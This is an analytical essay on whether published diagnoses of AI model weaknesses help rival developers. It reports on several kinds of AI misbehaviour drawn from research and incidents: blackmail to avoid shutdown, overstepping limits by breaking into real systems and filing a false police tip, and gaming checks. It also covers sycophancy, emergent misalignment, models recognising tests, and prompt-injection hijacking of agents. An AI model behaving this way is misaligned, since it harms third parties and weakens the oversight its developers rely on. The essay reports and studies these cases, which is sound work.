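OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, which push the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and some other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

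The new version did well on the sets of test questions, and most signs from the user trial were that people liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

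OpenAI already knew that its models could flatter users. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, its written rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But no test in its release process measured flattery, because the company hadn't ranked the problem highly enough.

OpenAI saw from usage and feedback that something was wrong about two days after releasing the update, and it had a tentative explanation within about a week of the release. The immediate repair was easy because the previous version still existed. A careful outside account of the update would have appeared only after all of this. An account published some months earlier, with a good way to measure flattery, might have helped more by persuading someone to add a test for it. OpenAI added one only after withdrawing the update.

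The trial with users made the failure harder to find. People like being flattered, so the model's flattery improved its results. More data of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

### A failure that outsiders found first

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues, a group outside the leading AI companies, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The examples contained nothing about ethics or world domination. The researchers then asked the model a small set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, and about a fifth of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

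Betley and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not turn malicious. Apparently the bad code alone was not enough to cause the harm, which came partly from learning to deceive the user.

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI followed up on the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied patterns in the model's internal activity and found that one, which they called a toxic persona, became more active after the harmful training. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, the model gave more malicious answers, and when they suppressed it, the model gave fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

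Outsiders found the failure and narrowed down its cause, using a service that OpenAI sells to anyone who wants to train its models further. OpenAI's staff gave it high priority after reading about it, and got further than the outsiders in explaining and fixing it because they could inspect the model's internals. Someone at OpenAI may have seen the effect earlier and kept quiet, but the company's paper presents it as a discovery by Betley and colleagues. A leading developer therefore seems to have learned something important from a publication and had the skill to use it well.

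In November 2025, Anthropic, another leading developer, published a paper about an experimental model trained in real coding environments it had used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. Betley and colleagues had used deliberately harmful examples, which a company would be unlikely to choose for training. Anthropic's experiment showed that ordinary-looking training could cause similar problems when a model learned to cheat at its tasks.

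Developers sometimes find their models' weaknesses before outsiders do. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company, where the model could read that the company planned to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude often resorted to blackmail, in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic then ran similar tests on other companies' models and published the results, so its rivals learned of the failure from Anthropic. Anthropic took longer to explain the behavior, which it later attributed to stories on the internet that portray AI as evil.

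A company can also lose track of a failure it once saw clearly. By the time Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail and two other extreme scenarios, the model often remarked that it was being tested. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it left out the full results because it didn't trust them to show how the model would behave in a real emergency. So a good score on a private test may mean only that the model recognised the test.

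### Two leaders test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic reported that in simulated conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering, did as well as Anthropic's models or better. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

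OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined much less often but gave more wrong answers. The Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to trick them into breaking their rules.

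The companies already knew about some of these weaknesses. OpenAI had trouble with flattery in April. Anthropic must have known that its models often declined to answer, since any test of factual questions would show it, and may have preferred that to wrong answers. But comparison with a rival's model can change how a company ranks a failure it had already seen. Frequent refusals may look sensible until a rival's model answers many of the same questions correctly, and a willingness to help with dangerous requests looks worse when a rival's model refuses them.

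The companies could also examine each other's models better than most outsiders could, because each relaxed some of its external safeguards for the exercise. Each had worked harder to improve its models against its own tests than against its rival's, so the rival's tests were more likely to expose weaknesses it had neglected. The exercise suggests that two leading developers can miss different weaknesses, even when they employ similar people and sell similar products.

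### Unintended actions on real websites

By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to its developer's intent, to complete a task. Claude models also broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic dates the earliest of these incidents to April but did not disclose them until 30 July.

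The tests were exercises in which a model tries to break into a practice target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and they could reach the internet. The company found the break-ins after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September it had found a fourth incident and scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

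This is some evidence against the claim that leaders already know their models' weaknesses. Anthropic had a complete record of what its models had done and employed people to study this sort of behaviour, but it learned of the incidents only because a rival had published an account of its own. Anthropic had lacked a reason to search its records for that failure, and a disclosure by an outside researcher could also have given it one.

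Anthropic examined the incidents in September and attributed them to two tendencies. Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both, so the company knew about the tendencies in general terms but not how severe they could become.

Anthropic found more cases when it looked beyond security tests. On 9 October it published a report on unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in one of the site's scripts and used it to run commands on the university's server. In others, models obtained information that websites charge for, or used link shorteners to get round limits on their internet tools. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access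 in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes these cases and reports that Anthropic considered their effects minimal and much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

The case that drew the most attention involved an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in the form for tips, claiming that it might have seen someone who matched the description. The site marked the message as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

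The instructions were partly at fault. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms. That omission doesn't explain a separate run in which Haiku 4.5 sent a form to a government website after Anthropic had told it to stop before that step.

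Anthropic attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes this explanation. Anthropic traced the habit partly to training environments that may have taught models to expect a reward for finding loopholes. It is removing or fixing those environments, and has built tools to block such actions. The tools stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested them. That is encouraging, but it wasn't a hard test because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

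UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reported that Anthropic acknowledged its training for good behaviour was still insufficient for web search and computer use, and that it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate search of recent tests, which found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of the company's test environments. The search did find several mistakes in how staff had set up the environments. Models had used those mistakes, but had not compromised any outside system.

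### Weaknesses that cost sales

Companies have a reason to find out what their models can't do, because a customer whose coding agent keeps writing broken software will complain or switch to a rival. Bad behaviour doesn't always lead customers to complain or leave. Users gave the flattering GPT-4o good ratings, and the Philadelphia police, who had to deal with the false tip, weren't involved as Anthropic's customers.

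In early 2025, OpenAI had a broad set of tests for mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and strict checks for some severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Its tests for invented facts and deception were mostly used to track progress and could not by themselves stop a release. OpenAI admitted that it had reviewed general behaviour less thoroughly and less formally than the dangers it formally tracked, and said it would in future treat behavioural problems as grounds for holding back a model.

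Even severe dangers can go unmeasured until someone writes the right test. Claude Opus 4.5 had been on sale since November 2025 when Anthropic reported, in February 2026, that new tests had shown it and Opus 4.6 to be unusually easy to misuse in some settings where the model operates a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

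Capability and behaviour overlap, however. Persistence is useful when an agent has to get round an ordinary software fault, but it becomes a problem when the agent gets round a deliberate restriction. Some capability weaknesses also have little effect on sales. Hardly anyone pays for a model to count tangled loops, and a company that concentrates on difficult professional work may overlook mistakes that a child would spot.

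Leading developers probably know their models' capability weaknesses better than the models' strange or harmful behaviour, at least where those weaknesses matter to paying customers. This strengthens the case against publishing, because these are the weaknesses a follower would most want to fix to catch up. Leaders are more likely to learn something new from an account of strange or harmful behaviour, and fixing that behaviour may do little to change which company has the most capable model.

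The public record may exaggerate the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic explained themselves publicly because their models had upset users or interfered with other people's computers. A company that discovers late that its model can't read a certain kind of chart can fix this in the next version without telling anyone, so overlooked capability weaknesses are much less likely to appear in the public record.

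## Whether followers learn what they could not find alone

A follower gains from a published account of a weakness only if its own models have the weakness, it would not soon have found the problem alone, and its engineers can fix it. Much of the evidence on these points comes from followers themselves. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that release open-weight models, publish long technical reports that describe some of their models' failures and how they tried to fix them.

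### Weaknesses that followers share

A follower's models are weaker overall, so they usually fail where a leader's models fail, but there are exceptions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, compares V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at everyday Chinese writing. V4-Pro won 62.7% of the comparisons and Gemini 34.1%, mainly because Gemini sometimes wrote in its own style when the user had explicitly asked for something else. Here a follower published a leader's weakness, and Google could read about it for free.

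A published weakness may also involve an ability that a follower's model lacks. When DeepSeek wrote the V4 report, it was still working on enabling its models to handle pictures and other media, so a study of why models misread pictures would have been no use for V4. The study would have become useful a little later, since *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that can analyse complicated charts.

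### How an automated search works

A follower can use a language model to look for weaknesses in its own model. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method for this that needs very little human work and has been released as a toolkit.

The search starts with an existing public test, such as a set of academic exam questions. The program asks the target model these questions until it has collected a certain number of failures, then searches outwards from each one in two ways. A broad search looks for new topics on which the model fails. A narrow search makes small changes to a question the model got wrong, such as replacing a name, to see whether the model fails again.

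At each step the program has to decide which earlier question to build on. It keeps a count $N(v)$ of the new questions that have come out of question $v$, and a count $E(v)$ of those that the target got wrong. It then favours the question with the highest value of

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $u$ is the question that $v$ came from and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The fraction is high for questions that have led to many failures, and the square root is high for questions that the program has hardly explored.

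As an invented example, let $\beta=0.5$ and $N(u)=14$. Question A has led to ten new questions and six failures, so it scores $0.60+0.26=0.86$. Question B has led to two new questions and one failure, so it scores $0.50+0.57=1.07$. The program builds on B next, even though A has the higher failure rate, because two tries are too few to judge B.

A language model then writes the new question. In the broad search, it gets examples of the topics already covered and has to choose a different topic. In the narrow search, it alters the question the program picked. It can run code and search the web to work out the correct answer. The target model answers the question, another model checks that answer against the correct one, and the program updates its counts.

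After the search, a language model describes what went wrong in each failed answer. The program then groups the failures by both question and description, because grouping by question alone would tend to put all the chemistry questions together, whatever mistake the target had made. For each group, a language model reads a few typical failures, some borderline ones, and the most similar questions that the target got right, then writes a short description of the weakness. The correct answers are meant to keep it from describing the weakness too broadly.

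### What a diagnosis costs

Huang and colleagues used an automated search to generate 500 questions for each of 12 models. DeepSeek V3.2 got between 36% and 46% of them wrong, depending on which test the search started from. Its failures on existing tests formed four groups, while those from the search formed ten smaller, more specific ones. Each question cost less than ten cents on average, so a set of 500 cost less than $50. A company would also have to pay someone to run the search and read the results, but that is still cheap for a company that trains its own models.

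A follower gains less from someone else's diagnosis when it could have found the weakness quickly on its own. In the earlier invented example, the follower gains 1.26 points per published weakness if it would have needed six months to find each one, but 0.21 points if it would have needed one month.

Publishing the toolkit itself helps followers. But once a follower is using it, they gain less from later reports of the kinds of weakness it can find.

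A follower can search for weaknesses without a leader's permission, because an open-weight model can write the questions. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write them in the main experiment, but also tried Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. With Llama's questions, the search found 12 groups of failures in DeepSeek V3.2, compared with nine when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions. Some of the extra failures may be mistakes by Llama, a weaker question writer.

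The results need checking. Human reviewers judged about 94% of a sample of reference answers to be correct. If the other 6% are wrong and DeepSeek V3.2 answered those questions correctly, up to 18% of its failures could be false alarms where its failure rate was 36%. Huang and colleagues also report, for five models, that between 32% and 51% of failures didn't fit into any group, so these may have been isolated errors rather than weaknesses.

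A bigger limitation is that the search covers only questions with a definite correct answer. It wouldn't have found GPT-4o flattering its users or Claude sending a false tip to the police. The tests it started from consist of text, so the $50 is a poor guide to the price of diagnosing a problem with pictures. The search can also describe a pattern of mistakes, but it can't identify what in the training caused it.

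Huang and colleagues also ran the search on successive OpenAI models. They found 16 groups of failures in GPT-3.5 and five in GPT-5.2, one of which concerned a specialised topic in spectroscopy. A follower's model may well fail on that topic too, but its developer probably has more urgent problems to fix. A description of the best models' remaining failures can therefore be accurate about a follower's model but of little use to the follower.

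### What followers find out for themselves

DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its model knew less about the world than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, needed more text to reach answers of similar quality, and did worse on complex tasks. Anyone could have found the knowledge gap through public tests, but DeepSeek also knew that it came from using less computing power for training.

For V4, DeepSeek built private tests based on how customers use its models. In one, human graders compared V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks in Chinese, without knowing which model had done the work. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the comparisons. Based on the graders' scores, it sometimes overlooked formatting instructions, and DeepSeek found it weak at condensing long texts and designing slides.

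To test coding, DeepSeek collected about 200 difficult tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept the 30 best. V4-Pro passed 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding every day. Just over half were ready to make it their main coding model, and another 39% leaned that way. But respondents complained of trivial mistakes, misread instructions and occasional overthinking.

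An outsider would have struggled to produce this, but DeepSeek, like leading developers, had the tasks, the engineers and months of daily use. It has fewer customers than OpenAI, so it probably sees fewer rare failures. But a few dozen engineers working with a model all day quickly find the common ones, which matter most to DeepSeek's customers.

Z.ai also found a weakness through its own work. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the model became much less accurate during long web searches, once it had accumulated more than about 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words. DeepSeek had already published a remedy for overlong searches, which was to delete all the earlier results and start again. Z.ai instead kept the results of the five most recent steps and replaced older ones with a short note saying they had been left out. This raised the model's score on a test of difficult web searches from 55.3%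 to 62.0%, and combining the two methods raised it to 75.9%.

So Z.ai found the problem itself and took part of the fix from another follower. DeepSeek in turn credits Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with pointing out technical faults in a public coding test. The outside work these reports use most is public tests, including several from OpenAI. Followers learn from these tests how far they trail. On one test of factual knowledge, V4-Pro scored 57.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

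Technical reports are partly advertisements, though, and a company has little reason to mention that an engineer first read about a failure in somebody's essay. If a report doesn't mention outside diagnoses, that is only weak evidence that they didn't help.

### Repairs that need more than a diagnosis

DeepSeek, a follower, knew that its models were weak on factual knowledge and knew the cause. In the V3.2 report, the company said it planned to fix the problem by using more computing power in training. V4-Pro then scored about 20 percentage points higher than earlier open-weight models on the factual test, but it still trailed Gemini by almost 18 points. More papers on what DeepSeek's models don't know would hardly have helped, because the company lacked computing power.

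Other repairs take little work once a developer knows what to fix. Z.ai's change to web searches, for example, didn't require retraining the model. Z.ai had to do more to fix GLM-5's slides, which it found were often the wrong shape. It trained the model with automatic checks on the layout, and the share of slides with the right proportions rose from 40% to 92%. During training, the model learned to pass the checks by cutting off text that didn't fit, so Z.ai had to change the checks to prevent this. A paper that only reported badly shaped slides would have saved Z.ai very little of this work.

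DeepSeek also improved quickly at coding. In its V4 report, it acknowledged that open-weight models still lagged behind closed ones as coding agents. On one later coding test, V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, scored 54.4%, while its successor V4.1-Flash scored 74.2%, slightly above the scores DeepSeek reported for Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Huang and colleagues tested whether weaknesses found by an automated search could be fixed through training. They trained two models on a mixture of questions the search had found they got wrong and questions they got right. Both models improved on other difficult questions from the search without getting worse on ordinary tests. Most of the benefit came from the first 150 to 200 training questions, and larger sets gave slightly worse results, perhaps because they contained too many similar failures.

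This is encouraging for a follower with little money. But the difficult questions in the final test came from the same search as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the models got better at anything else. The search also produces both the diagnosis and the training material, so a follower that can run it for a few dollars doesn't need to wait for anyone to publish them.

### Agents that obey planted instructions

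An AI agent that reads email or web pages for its user may come across text that an attacker has disguised as an instruction. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it. Because of government tests from 2025 and 2026, agent hijacking is the best available case for tracing one weakness from a public warning to a possible repair.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and passed on login details.

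Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a better result for a follower. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office and hid attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It started with 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever had worked best against each model in a trial round. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then had an automated system invent new attacks and adapt them to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to take more attempts to break than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI tested the US models with the extra protections their developers add for customers, but ran the open-weight models without any. Some of the difference may therefore come from those protections rather than from the models themselves.

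The episode shows that a follower's model can withstand the known attacks, but it doesn't establish that Z.ai read the warning about DeepSeek and fixed the problem in its own model. The timing is consistent with that explanation. But the 2025 report didn't cover any of Z.ai's models, and GLM models may already have been fairly resistant by then, leaving less to repair.

Z.ai could also have learned about the problem elsewhere. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes several earlier studies of planted instructions. In one, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed the planted instruction in roughly a quarter of 1,054 test cases. Researchers had also published a partial defence, which trains models to give more weight to trusted instructions than to text they come across. The studies and the defence were public before CAISI's first report, so the only thing Z.ai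 learned from the report may have been that the problem was embarrassing.

There is no comparison group either, since every developer could read the same warning. If the warning had been enough, DeepSeek should have benefited most, because it was about DeepSeek's models. Yet in CAISI's 2026 security tests, GLM-5.2 outlasted the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. V4 may still have been far better than R1-0528, but three followers with access to the same publications got different results, which suggests that how they used the information mattered more than having it.

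GLM-5.2 resisted known attacks almost perfectly but did less well against new ones. We would expect this if its developer had trained it on public attacks, although a more general improvement could have produced the same results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that existing defences reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because models don't reliably separate instructions from other text.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similarly uneven in handling harmful requests. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. If Z.ai followed the public literature, it seems to have fixed the weaknesses that outsiders test for most often.

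A more convincing study would compare many pairs of similar weaknesses in the same company's models, where outsiders had published only one of each pair. If the published weaknesses consistently disappeared sooner, publication would be the likely reason. Nobody seems to have done such a study yet.

### What Anthropic chose to keep secret

Companies' decisions about secrecy are another clue to what would help their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

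Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

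Anthropic mostly withheld information about its progress and methods, not about what its models get wrong. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who wrote that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive, so concern about an accelerating race wasn't the only motive.

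There was one partial exception. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks in its research, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Such an analysis is closer to a diagnosis than a list of successes is. A follower could learn from it which obstacles to prepare for, or which ones turned out not to matter.

Anthropic has been much more open about its models' misbehaviour, including blackmail in tests and break-ins at real companies, than about its methods. This suggests that it thinks competitors would gain more from its methods than from knowing its models' weaknesses. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic could hardly keep a break-in secret once it had to inform the victims, and it may know of capability weaknesses that it has never published.

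A follower can also learn from a leader by training its own model on the leader's answers. For many repairs this is probably more useful than a published diagnosis, because it provides examples of the task done well instead of only showing that the follower's model does it badly. But it can't teach the follower's model to do something that the leader's model also gets wrong, such as untangling loops in a picture.

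## Public and private tests of the gap between leaders and followers

Followers' technical reports draw on public tests more than on any other outside work about model weaknesses. Anyone can read a public test's questions, so developers can study them, practise on similar tasks, or even train on the questions themselves. The people who run a private test withhold its questions from developers. If followers gain a lot from published questions, they should come closer to leaders on public tests than on private ones. They do, but a model can score higher without being better.

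### Measuring the gap in months

The capability gap is the number of months since a leader's model first matched the current level of a follower's model. Most measurements compare the best closed model with the best open-weight one, which leaves out followers that keep their weights private.

One method divides test scores into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses each step to when the first open-weight model does. For example, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, crossed several steps on various tests when OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1 crossed the same steps when it came out on 20 January 2025, so the gap on each was 4.3 months.

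That figure measures how far behind R1 was in January 2025. It doesn't measure how long followers will need to match today's best closed models, because the lag at each level of performance keeps growing until an open-weight model reaches that level.

In 2026, open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, based on 17 tests and about 110 such crossings. The gap was smallest on both kinds of test around the release of R1 and has grown since.

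However, the nine public tests and the eight private ones don't cover the same subjects. All three tests of reasoning are private, so if followers are worse at reasoning, they will look worse on private tests even if nobody has practised on the public ones. The figures also involve some guesswork, because few tests include every model. For most steps, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the first model on record was plausibly the first to reach that step, and people overruled it in several cases.

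### Two months behind or eight

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading models depended on the tests used. CAISI (2026) evaluated the model soon after its release in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, which comes from school exams. If students sit different exams, their marks aren't directly comparable, because some exams are harder. Item response theory estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, looking for the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

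$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be about 14 times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

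The formula gives each model a single ability rating for all subjects, which fits V4 badly. V4 scored 96% or 97% on each of three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5, but on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%. When a model is this uneven, its overall rating depends on which subjects the tester includes and how much each one counts.

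CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran V4 on only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning. If we apply CAISI's weights to the nine tests it ran on V4, the three on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 the most make up half of the total weight. A tester who focused mainly on science and mathematics would have found a much shorter gap. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it didn't pick them to make V4 look bad.

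Only two of the nine tests were private. The third test on which V4 did badly, a set of 285 hacking challenges, is public. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on it and V4 scored about 32%, an estimate based on part of the test. DeepSeek hadn't reported a result on it. So some of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from DeepSeek's choice of tests, not from whether the questions were secret.

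### Two coding tests

A cleaner comparison would use a public and a private test of the same subject. SWE-bench Verified is a public test in which a model must fix reported bugs in 12 Python projects. CAISI built PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lists scores on both tests for five models. The table adds GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, from the V4 evaluation.

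| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Claude Opus 4.8, from a leading developer, also does worse on the private test, by 26 points, so the wider gap doesn't by itself show that Z.ai trained its model for the public test.

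In odds of success rather than points, Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by about the same ratio on the public and private tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, Opus 4.8's odds are 6.8 to 1 and GLM-5.2's are 3.0 to 1. On PortBench, which is private, they are 1.54 to 1 and 0.72 to 1. Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's in both cases. A single level of ability for each model would produce this pattern, even if GLM-5.2 had no special advantage on the public test. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because its odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one.

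This calculation is rough because PortBench gives partial credit, its scores are uncertain by about four points either way, and each test mixes easy and hard tasks. The near-perfect match is therefore partly luck.

GPT-5.4 mini is a further reason for caution, because it comes from a leader but scores almost the same as the two followers' models. OpenAI may have tuned its small model to the public test too, or rewriting a whole program may be much harder for weaker models than repairing a single fault.

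### Models that have seen the answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

One problem with SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, is that many of its tasks are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138. In one case, a model could pass only if it named a new function `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions.

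About 82 of the tasks, or 16% of the test, are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview score higher in CAISI's results, so they must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. They may have guessed well or seen the answers before.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which occurs when a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects whose code many developers use to train their models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task to find out what they had memorized. All three could recall details of at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original fix, including the exact line numbers.

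The other two models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so all three came from leaders, including OpenAI itself. OpenAI's evidence is therefore about leaders, though people often suspect followers of training on test questions. If every developer trains on the same public code, contamination raises everyone's scores and needn't bring followers closer to leaders. It does bring them closer if they train on that code more than leaders do, or if leaders are already near the highest possible score.

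OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and found much less evidence of contamination in it. Within eight months, the best scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some broken tasks fail correct solutions and others pass incomplete ones, so it's hard to say how much of the rise was real.

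Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that models did significantly better after it upgraded its testing software and raised the models' limits in February 2026. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The best models are only a few points apart on those tests, so the prompt could matter more than the choice of model.

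### Other estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, also based on item response theory. It estimates each test's difficulty and how sharply scores rise with ability, so a test that barely separates good models from mediocre ones counts for less. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

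These gaps are short partly because Epoch AI defines catching up generously. It recalculates its index many times, each time with a random selection of the test scores, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the gap grows from four months to six. That two-month difference comes from the definition alone and is about half the difference between public and private tests.

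Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, because followers seem to do worse on private tests and leaders don't always release their best models. Its later measurements of single subjects showed longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 gap of about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photographs. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched the level the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier.

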